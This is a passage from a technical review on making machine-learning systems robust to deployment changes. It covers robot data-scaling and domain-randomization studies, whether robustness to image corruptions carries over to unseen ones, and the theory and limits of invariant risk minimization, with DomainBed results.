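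A ranking also depends on what the training data covered and how far the test moves each factor. In the trials by Liao and colleagues, table height mattered least of the three factors. Their training data included tables one and three inches above a reference level, and the new height was two inches, while the camera moved about two and a half feet. Table height was the most damaging change for Majumdar and colleagues, who had recorded their original demonstrations at a single height.

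### New places and objects, or more demonstrations

Developers can also vary many factors at once by recording demonstrations in more places and with more objects. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps, using more than 40,000 demonstrations collected with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 real-world trials. The main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

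As the number of training environments or objects grew, the gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per environment. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments but made almost no difference with 16.

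Lin, Hu and colleagues recommend collecting data in many environments, with one object in each and about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. With 32 pairs, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new environments with new objects. For the two tasks added to check this advice, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Further progress would take much more data. Their curve for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, although this extrapolates a long way from six data points.

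They varied whole environments because controlling factors one at a time cannot cover everything that differs between real places. A team that records in 32 kitchens changes the lamps, clutter and worktops without listing them. But it cannot tell which of these changes helped, and anything that all 32 kitchens share, such as a standard worktop height, does not vary.

Later work mostly supports variety over repetition. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, pretrained policies on three equal-sized samples from one large robot dataset, then fine-tuned them on the same four tasks. The average score was 0.46 with a sample drawn from every task in the dataset, 0.36 with a sample of the tasks most relevant to the tests, and 0.33 with a sample restricted to a tenth of the settings. The most varied sample produced the best score even though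 it contained fewer recordings of the skills the tests required.

Varying the demonstrators is less clearly helpful. Shi and colleagues found that differences in working speed hurt the policy's performance, and that correcting for them improved it by 15%. *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of first-person recordings of people at work, reports that adding demonstrators helped when the total hours of data stayed fixed, though adding new scenes helped most reliably. Some of its tests used recordings of unfamiliar people, which may explain why varying the demonstrators helped more there.

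The studies also differ on whether new scenes or new objects matter more. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 further by trial and error on simulated household picking tasks. More training scenes helped most in unseen scenes, and more training objects helped most with unseen objects. Only adding objects improved on the original policy in both unseen scenes and unseen objects. Training with a single object, even across 16 scenes, barely improved performance on other objects.

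Lin, Hu and colleagues had found new objects easier to handle. The results probably differ because their new objects belonged to the same category as the old ones, such as another bottle, while Korniak and colleagues tested different kinds of object, such as knives after training on ladles and pots. A different kind of object often needs a different grasp, so it changes the correct action as well as the image.

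Some visual factors also need far more variety than others. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that success from new camera perspectives rose from 27% to 43% when its supplementary image data included 10,000 environments instead of 100. Its results suggest that lighting and distracting objects need less variety.

### What the measurements presuppose

Like the algorithms that set simulator ranges, these methods can only rank factors that someone has listed, and they also need a way to test each one. Measuring a scaling curve requires existing demonstrations that vary the factor, so that they can be removed and added back. RoboART needs no such demonstrations, but someone has to name the change and it has to be visible, so RoboART can't test the effect of a heavier box that looks the same.

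A factor can also go unmeasured because it is hard to vary. Zha and colleagues varied table height in simulation but left it out of their real-robot experiments because it was hard to change. Their real-robot curves therefore could not have shown that table height deserved data, even if it mattered a great deal.

Some methods select training data without naming factors. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025), for example, estimates how much each part of an existing robot dataset helps or harms a policy, then trains on the most useful parts. But it needs a few demonstrations of the target task to make these estimates. A developer who doesn't yet know the deployment conditions can demonstrate the task, but not under those conditions.

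In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu et al., 2026), one person gave a demonstration while another disturbed the scene, for instance by turning an object or taking a packed item back out. This produced difficulties that would have been hard to list in advance. In simulated grocery packing, the success rate was 69.7% with this data and 54.7% with standard demonstrations. The second person can only make changes that are possible during a demonstration, so they could move a box but probably not replace the table.

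## Whether robustness carries over to factors left fixed

Whatever method developers use to choose factors, they leave some fixed. They may still hope that varying the others makes a system more robust in general. If it does, the warehouse robot, after training under many lamps and with many slippery boxes, would also cope better with a taller table. Researchers can check this by training on one set of changes and testing on another. Images are the easiest place to start, because a program can distort a photograph in dozens of ways with little effort.

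### One kind of noise and another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers from scratch, each on photographs with one type of distortion, such as blur, low contrast, rotation or noise. The networks sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. On the distortions they had trained on, the networks consistently beat people who saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second.

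Two of the distortions were kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look very similar to people, although the researchers compared them only informally. But a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one type of noise. These networks did well on all the distortions they were trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the omitted noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70% on it.

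A similar experiment a year later had a different result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a test set of small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they trained a network on the others and tested it on the one left out. They omitted two corruptions from this experiment for technical reasons. The table shows some of the results.

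| Corruption left out of training | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 85% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 91% |
| Brightness | 95% | 94% |

Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so robustness carried over to much the same distortion that the networks had failed on in 2018. The two experiments differ in many ways, including image size, but one difference that may matter is that most corruptions in CIFAR-10-C resemble others in the set. A network that never trains on impulse noise still trains on two other kinds of noise. In the 2018 experiment, the only other noise was uniform noise, which the researchers added after turning the picture grey and cutting its contrast to 30%. Accuracy on fog and brightness improved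 very little in the later experiment, though it was already high.

### A measure of similarity

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tried to measure how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption. They had noticed that some models performed well on motion blur although their training included no blur. The training augmentation overlaid shifted copies of each image, which looks rather like blur. Researchers normally remove a benchmark's own corruptions from their training augmentations, but this does not exclude augmentations that closely resemble those corruptions.

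Their measure starts from a classifier that has trained with standard augmentation only. Its last hidden layer turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, f̂(*x*). They describe a transformation *t* by the average change it makes to that list:

f(*t*) = E[f̂(*t*(*x*)) − f̂(*x*)].

An augmentation scheme is a random mixture of transformations. To compare a scheme with a corruption, they draw many transformations *a* from the scheme and find the one nearest to the corruption's average description:

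distance = min over *a* of ‖f(*a*) − E[f(*c*)]‖,

where *c* ranges over random versions of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance.

The distance measure uses the nearest transformation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In a side experiment, networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur were tested on impulse noise. Their error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training had fallen almost to zero. The distance between the average training and test transformations rose steadily as that share fell, so it would have predicted the error poorly.

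For the main test, Mintun and colleagues trained a model with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple transformations. They compared each combination's distance from each corruption in CIFAR-10-C with the model's error on that corruption. A smaller distance generally went with a smaller error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. Combinations that included solarization, which adds bright pixels, were closer to impulse noise, and models trained with them made fewer errors on it, but these combinations were no closer to motion blur. Combinations that included sideways shifts showed the opposite pattern.

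The measure worked badly for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Brightness varies widely between images, and the researchers suspect their averaged description represents it poorly.

They also tested how often the similar transformations need to appear, using AugMix, which chains simple transformations together and blends the results. Training only on the AugMix transformations closest to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about 1 point over ordinary AugMix, while training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about 5 points. Including similar transformations mattered more than including them often, so a developer can add many kinds of variation, each appearing rarely, and lose little on any one of them.

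### Gains that shrank on new corruptions

If an augmentation works because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that don't resemble it. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that, by their measure, were farthest from the standard set. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary model made about as many errors on the new set as on the standard one, and they fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed.

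The table gives error rates on ImageNet photographs. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the images. AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that an algorithm selected. Stylized training repaints the images in the styles of other pictures. DeepAugment passes the images through a network with randomly distorted weights.

| Training | Error on standard corruptions | Error on new corruptions | Improvement on standard set | Improvement on new set |
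|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored the same on the standard corruptions but differed by four points on the new ones. A developer who compared them only on the standard benchmark would have had no reason to prefer either.

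The remaining gains depended largely on two of the ten new corruptions. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. One of the two is a noise that looks rather like impulse noise, so the measure probably overstated how new it was. Some augmentations also made results worse. On the small CIFAR-10 images, Patch Gaussian raised the error rate under chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that some lenses produce, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

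Five models whose robustness came mainly from their architecture or training data showed no consistent drop on the new set, so the set is not simply harder.

### Robustness to fine damage at the cost of coarse damage

Yin and colleagues had already offered an explanation for such trade-offs. The low-frequency waves that make up an image carry broad patterns of light and colour, and the high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Random noise disturbs the fine detail much more than it does the broad patterns, relative to what a natural image contains. Fog and low contrast mostly alter the broad patterns.

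They compared ordinary training, training on images with added Gaussian noise, and training with AutoAugment. They removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the test set includes both.

| Corruption in CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise added | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 91% | 81% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |
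| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 86% |

The noise-trained model performs better on average than the ordinary one, but it would be the worse choice for a camera at a foggy harbour. According to Yin and colleagues, the noise made fine detail unreliable, so the model came to depend more on broad patterns and its performance dropped more when something altered them. Similarly, the UrbanCars classifiers relied more on one shortcut when training suppressed the other.

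Two further tests support this account. In the first, the researchers added waves to the test images, one frequency at a time. The noise-trained model withstood high frequencies far better than the ordinary model, but the lowest frequencies worse. In the second, they trained a model behind a filter that removed fine detail, with no added noise. Like the noise-trained model, it improved on noise and blur but got worse on fog and low contrast.

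A third test counted against the idea that frequency alone determines whether robustness carries over. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same strength at each frequency as fog. This should have made the model better at recognising objects in fog, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the densest. The training did make the model more robust to low-frequency waves, so a mismatch in frequency doesn't explain the failure. Yin and colleagues suggest that it happened because most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies, so a model that ignores broad patterns has much less left to use than one that ignores fine detail.

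### Broad mixtures

AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, although it had been tuned only for accuracy on undamaged images. In another comparison on CIFAR-10-C, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *VITA*, averaged error rates across four network architectures. The average was 29.0% with ordinary training and 12.5% with AugMix. Two narrow augmentations did slightly worse than ordinary training: Cutout, which blanks out part of each image (30.2%), and CutMix, which pastes in a patch from another image (30.3%). Part of AugMix's advantage may come from an extra training term that rewards consistent outputs across altered copies of an image.

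Robustness from a broad mixture of alterations probably carries over further because a new corruption is more likely to resemble one of them. If so, breadth doesn't make a model robust in general, and a broad mixture may not help with a corruption unlike any it contains. AugMix barely changed the error on several of the new ImageNet corruptions. On images covered in one type of sparkle, for example, the error fell from 76.7% to 76.4%.

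Artificial alterations may also miss differences between real places and cameras. *SimROD* (Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2021) cites an extensive study of natural shifts in which only training on more diverse data effectively improved robustness.

### Large pretrained models

Models trained on web images have the broadest training data, which makes it harder to test whether their robustness carries over. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A web-trained model may therefore do well on the standard corruptions because it has trained on them.

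They therefore designed six distortions that are very unlikely to occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with image patches like stickers. They tested 58 vision models on the same kind of 16-category task that Geirhos and colleagues had used. One of them, a large model trained on web images and then on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly. The table shows its accuracy on each distortion, first without training on the distortions and then after fine-tuning on them.

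| Distortion | Without training on it | After fine-tuning on the same distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The first column measures carry-over, and the second shows how much usable information the distortion leaves in the picture. Broad pretraining gave some robustness to all six distortions, since the scores in the first column are all above the roughly 6% that guessing would again achieve. But they are well below what was possible with the information left in the pictures.

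The researchers also tested 19 people on these distortions. The best models did about as well as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and far better on the other three. In the 2018 study, people were more robust than standard networks on most distortions. The newer comparison included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced, so current models would probably score higher.

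### A walking robot without randomization

In robotics, the varied factors are often physical parameters, and those left fixed may be forces or terrain that are new to the robot. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) studied the Laikago, a four-legged robot. An earlier project had failed to transfer policies directly from simulation to this robot and had to adapt them further on the real machine.

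Xie and colleagues trained trotting and pacing policies without randomizing the robot's dynamics, and both worked on the real robot. The robot carried an extra 10 kilograms while trotting and 8 while pacing. With either policy, it walked up 4-degree slopes and down 6-degree slopes and recovered from shoves, although training had included neither slopes nor shoves. Since no factors were varied in training, this robustness could not have carried over from varying other factors.

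The researchers traced the earlier failure to two design choices. Their own policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier ones lacked. Their policies also used low proportional gains, which set how hard each motor pulls its joint towards the commanded angle. With a high gain, a foot that meets the ground earlier or later than expected produces a large, badly timed force.

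They then put each flaw back and asked whether randomization could make up for it. Training varied the robot's mass, inertia, motor gain and latency. They deliberately left out sideways pushes and slopes to see whether robustness would spread to them. These are the limits that the policies could withstand in simulation, averaged over three policies for each design:

| Design | Sideways push | Slope up | Slope down |
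|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 43 N | 13° | 11° |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 22 N | 4° | 7° |
| Same, with randomization | 13 N | 4° | 9° |
| Trotting, standard design | 50 N | 11° | 6° |
| Trotting, stiff motors | 18 N | 10° | 5° |
| Same, with randomization | 12 N | 12° | 1° |

Randomization did not help with pushes in either design, and its effect on slopes was mixed. With three policies each, some of these differences could be due to chance. Neither flawed design worked on the real robot, with or without randomization. Supplying the velocity estimate nearly doubled the push that the pacing robot could withstand, and no randomization came close to that improvement.

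Varying a factor in training did not reliably make policies more robust to that factor. Randomization raised latency tolerance from 12 to 38 milliseconds in one design and from 17 to 41 in the other. But it reduced the extra mass that the pacing robot could carry from 18 kilograms to 9, though this test went far beyond the 20% variation used in training. The researchers think the randomized policies became too cautious. With the standard design, randomization also lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

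Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause trouble. When they varied only latency, up to 20 milliseconds, the policy tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot, compared with 17 before. Robustness therefore extended somewhat beyond the range varied in training, which is less demanding than extending to a factor left fixed.

### Random forces in place of named parameters

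Some training disturbances are not tied to any one parameter. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, trained a robot arm in a simulator that applied random forces to the robot's joints and the objects at every time step. They left the simulator's physical parameters at their best estimates. For comparison, they trained policies in the usual way, by randomizing dozens of parameters such as masses, friction and sensor delays.

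The arm had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. These are the success rates on the real arm for policies that act on the current observation alone:

| Task | No randomization | Randomized parameters | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 19% | 62% | 86% |
| Pushing | 19% | 33% | 81% |
| Sliding | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The reaching and pushing figures each come from 21 attempts and the sliding figures from seven, so 14% in sliding is a single success. The object fell off the plate in four of the seven attempts with the force-trained policy and in none with the parameter-trained one. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did at least as well, with no strong overall winner.

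Part of the difference may come from how easily the policies learned. The parameter-trained policy succeeded in 55% of its simulated pushing trials, while the force-trained one succeeded in all of them. Tuning effort also matters. The team spent several days setting the parameter ranges and a few hours setting the forces, which took 7 to 13 numbers to specify. With more tuning, or with an algorithm that sets the ranges automatically, randomizing parameters might have worked as well.

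Random forces in training can stand in for a wrong parameter because the error can be written as an extra force. If the simulator gives an object a mass *m* but the real mass is *m* + *d*, then a force *F* on the real object produces an acceleration *a* that satisfies (*m* + *d*)*a* = *F*, or *ma* = *F* − *da*. The real object moves exactly as the simulated one would if an extra force of −*da* acted on it. An error in friction can also be written as an extra force. Training a policy to handle random forces of about that size therefore prepares it for errors in many parameters at once, including ones that nobody listed. The match is only rough, since the random forces average out over time and an error in mass does not.

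### Legs of the wrong length

Developers usually randomize what they can't measure well, such as friction, and leave body dimensions alone because they know them exactly. In *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020) did the reverse. They trained one policy on a simulated Laikago robot whose leg segments varied from half to one and a half times their true length. They trained another with randomized dynamics, using settings from an earlier project on a real robot.

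They tested both on a robot with normal legs and five changes that neither had been trained on. The scores are total rewards, so higher is better.

| Change at test time | No randomization | Randomized dynamics | Randomized leg lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,458 | 8,346 | 9,141 |
| One leg at half power | 597 | 8,010 | 7,463 |
| Motors weaker at high speed | 4,980 | 5,635 | 5,112 |
| Shifted joint angles | 79 | 220 | 5,401 |
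| Springy floor | 1,636 | 1,122 | 5,795 |
| Soft floor that the feet sink into | 1,368 | 508 | 7,305 |

Randomizing the dynamics helped with the two motor changes but hardly at all with the others, and it did worse than no randomization on both unusual floors. Randomizing leg lengths helped greatly with four of the five changes and reduced performance only slightly on the normal robot. All the tests were in simulation, and each score comes from the best of three trained policies, so every method looks better than it would in a typical run.

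Exarchos and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that leg length has unusually wide effects. It enters the equations for inertia, gravity and every contact force, whereas friction matters only while a foot is touching something.

A second experiment gives some indirect support. It used policies trained with the leg lengths as an input, and searched for the false lengths that worked best on the normal robot. With 30 trials in each changed setting, the average score rose from 2,204 to 7,248. With shifted joint angles, it rose from 657 to 7,277. A gait learned for legs of a different shape could evidently work for a normal robot whose joint angles were off.

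### When to expect carry-over

Together, these results suggest that robustness carries over from a varied factor to an unvaried one when both disturb the model's inputs, or the system's dynamics, in similar ways. If they disturb different things, varying the first in training may not improve robustness to the second, and may reduce it.

This can be made exact for a linear model that predicts *w*·*x*, where *w* is a list of weights. Suppose training adds a random disturbance with mean zero to the input *x*, and let Σ be the disturbance's covariance matrix, which records how large it is in each direction. The disturbance adds *w*ᵀΣ*w* to the expected squared error, and training lowers this term by shrinking the weights in the disturbed directions. In deployment, a different disturbance with covariance Σ′ adds *w*ᵀΣ′*w*. This term is small if the new disturbance lies in the same directions as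 the one in training, even if the two have different causes.

Take a classifier with two cues, fine detail and broad pattern. Each equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 0.25. By the rule used earlier for the three-cue example, both cues get a weight of 0.444. Now the developer adds noise with variance 0.75 to the fine detail during training. Its weight falls to 0.167, and the weight of the broad pattern rises to 0.667. The accuracies are:

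| Deployment | Ordinary training | Noise added to fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| No new disturbance | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Strong disturbance of fine detail (variance 4) | 83% | 96% |
| Strong disturbance of the broad pattern (variance 4) | 83% | 73% |

The last two rows resemble what Yin and colleagues found with noise and fog. The same augmentation protects against every disturbance of fine detail but increases the damage from any disturbance of the broad pattern.

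The explanation concerns what is similar to the network, so the two kinds of noise in the 2018 experiment need not be a counterexample, even though people find them very similar. A network may process a picture with a few extreme pixels quite differently from a grey one with small changes everywhere. This argument would be circular if "similar" just meant "whatever carries over". The minimal sample distance avoids that because it comes from a separate classifier that has trained on none of the augmentations under test. Its success with 12 of 15 corruptions is the best evidence for the explanation. The failed attempt to imitate fog shows that a cruder measure, such as matching frequencies, can be badly wrong.

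Similarity explains the robot results less well. A heavier body or a slower motor does not tip a robot sideways, so it makes sense that varying them gave no protection against pushes. But Xie and colleagues also found that varying mass lowered tolerance for extra mass, which similarity can't explain, though excessive caution might. In the arm experiments, real sensors had noise and delays that random forces do not imitate, so adding both to training should have helped. Instead, success fell from 86% to 71% in reaching and from 81% to 38% in pushing. Nobody in these robot studies measured similarity before running the tests, so for robots the explanation was mostly fitted to the results afterwards.

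It still gives the warehouse developers a way to think about factors they can't list. Lamp colour changes the image and friction changes the grip, but neither moves the point where the gripper meets a surface, so varying them is unlikely to prepare the robot for a taller table. Varying the length of the simulated arm, or adding an unknown offset to its height readings, would move that point. This might help with taller tables, sagging shelves and a badly mounted arm, provided the robot can see or feel where the surface is. Exarchos and colleagues tested only walking, and they say manipulation needs its own experiments.

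## Learning invariance from differences between datasets

Developers who can't list the factors that will change in deployment may still be able to collect data in several places where those factors differ. Invariance learning lets them use these differences without identifying the factors. They keep the datasets separate and train a model to use only the relations between input and label that hold in all of them.

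*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels from two countries. Each country's photographs form a training environment, meaning a dataset gathered under one set of conditions. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Grass predicts "cow" in both datasets, but its reliability varies, which suggests that the link depends on where the pictures were taken. A cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Developers often lose this information by shuffling data from different environments together. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike, which discarded information about which features are stable from one writer to the next.

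### The objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. Let *R*ᵉ(*w*∘Φ) be the model's average error in environment *e*. Ordinary training minimizes the sum of these errors. IRM minimizes the same sum under a condition:

minimize Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w*∘Φ), where *w* is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

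If a developer kept the features and refitted the classifier to any one environment, it would not change.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three quantities, where *x*₁ influences *y* and *y* influences *x*₂. The random variation in *x*₁ and *y* has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of *y* from *x*₁ alone is 1 × *x*₁ in both environments, but from *x*₂ alone it is 0.952 × *x*₂ in the first and 0.976 × *x*₂ in the second. When both are used, their best weights also differ, so only *x*₁ alone meets the condition. Ordinary training would rely mostly on *x*₂, which predicts *y* more closely here but becomes useless if something else starts to affect *x*₂.

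The condition is hard to impose on a neural network, because every candidate Φ would need a newly fitted classifier for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number *w* fixed at 1. It then penalizes any environment in which a small change to *w* would reduce the error:

minimize Σₑ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ᵉ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)²].

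The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a two-class version of MNIST. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 get the other, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

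*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies this task to two cues, shape and colour, so that the penalty is easy to calculate. The label and both cues are each +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The average of label × colour is 0.6 in the first environment (80% minus 20%) and 0.8 in the second, so a model that predicts *c* × colour has slopes of *c*² − 0.6*c* and *c*² − 0.8*c*. The best single value for the combined data is *c* = 0.7, which gives slopes of +0.07 and −0.07. The model is then overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, and only *c* = 0 makes both slopes zero. The average of label × shape is 0.5 in both environments, so a model that predicts 0.5 × shape has no penalty.

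The colour model still has the lower total error, 0.51 against 0.75. Its squared slopes add up to only 0.0098, so λ has to exceed about 24 before the shape model scores better. With a suitable λ, the method worked well on the real images:

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
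| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

### A cue that behaves the same everywhere

Suppose colour matches the label 85% of the time in both training environments. The average of label × colour is then 0.7 in each, and the model that predicts 0.7 × colour has zero slope in both. This model has no penalty and a lower error than the shape model, so IRM keeps the colour cue at any value of λ. The training data contain no evidence that colour is less reliable than shape.

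For the same reason, splitting one dataset at random achieves nothing, since both halves have the same distribution. The penalty also does not discourage relying on a factor that is constant across all the environments. If the warehouse developers record at two sites with 75-centimetre tables, always lowering the arm to 75 centimetres is the best rule at both.

### How many environments are enough

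Even when every nuisance varies between environments, a model can combine several of them into a cue that doesn't vary. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out when this happens in a simplified setting. The label is +1 or −1. Each example has stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label depends on the environment. Each feature equals the label times some strength, plus Gaussian noise. The model receives linear mixtures of these features, from which it could in principle recover each one. It has unlimited examples and knows which environment each came from.

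Let *E* be the number of training environments and *d* the number of environmental dimensions, the separate ways nuisances can vary. If *E* is greater than *d*, the best solution to the linear IRM problem uses only the stable features, except in rare coincidences. If *E* is *d* or less and the environments' strengths are linearly independent, the best solution also uses environmental features and has a lower training error than the truly invariant model.

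Suppose there are two nuisances, a background and a watermark, each with noise of variance 1. Their strengths are 1 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 1 in the second, but their sum has a strength of 1.5 in both, so IRM does not exclude it. A classifier that uses only a stable cue with strength 1 and the same noise is right 84% of the time. Adding the sum raises its accuracy to 93% in both environments. If both nuisances' correlations with the label reverse in deployment, accuracy falls to 47%.

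A third environment in which both strengths are 1 would solve the problem, because the sum would have a strength of 2 there, and no other combination is equally strong in all three. In general, finding a deceptive combination means solving *E* equations with *d* unknowns, which is usually possible until *E* exceeds *d*. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, below this threshold, a model that uses only environmental features can sometimes beat the invariant one in training. In the example, the sum alone gives the right answer 86% of the time.

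Real images may differ in hundreds of ways, and developers rarely have hundreds of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires more environments as the number of inputs grows, though they call this requirement pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), co-written by three of IRM's four inventors, reports tests of several methods on six small artificial problems. On one problem, which had five misleading dimensions, IRM came close to the best achievable error with about six environments, as the theory predicts. No method solved all six problems, and on the one modelled on the cows and camels, ordinary training did better than IRM.

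The outlook is worse when the mixture is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features on inputs typical of the training environments and relies on the nuisances everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental dimensions grows, so distinguishing it from an invariant model might take an enormous dataset. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same mistakes as an ordinary model. The proof shows that such a model exists and scores well, but not that training would find it.

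### When more environments do not help

Kamath and colleagues found a case with a single nuisance where the practical form of IRM fails no matter how many environments it has. They changed the coloured digits so that shape predicts the label 90% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. All the models give the label that shape indicates, but with different confidence. The last column shows the error when colour matches the label only 10% of the time. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 0.5.

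| Method | Confidence when shape and colour agree | Confidence when they disagree | Error with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions up or down together would help, so the penalty is zero when a model is too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others, as long as the two errors balance.

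For any fixed model in this example, the slope is a linear function of how often colour matches the label. A model with zero slope in two environments therefore has zero slope in all of them, so adding environments cannot rule out a wrong model that has zero slope in two. The correct model also has zero slope, and IRM picks whichever of the two has the lower training error. If colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in every training environment, IRM picks the wrong model, even with infinitely many environments. If the match rate averaged between 29% and 71% across the training environments, IRM would pick the correct model.

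When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on this version of the digits, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training. They also used another example to show that a strict invariance requirement is fragile. When the cues' reliabilities shifted by half a percentage point or less, as they might by chance in a finite sample, the solution became a model that predicts zero for every input.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

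The theory left open whether IRM and similar methods would help on ordinary images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped invent IRM, tested this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) with DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialized methods, holding out one environment at a time for testing.

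No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The results also depended on how the researchers chose settings such as λ:

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
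| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

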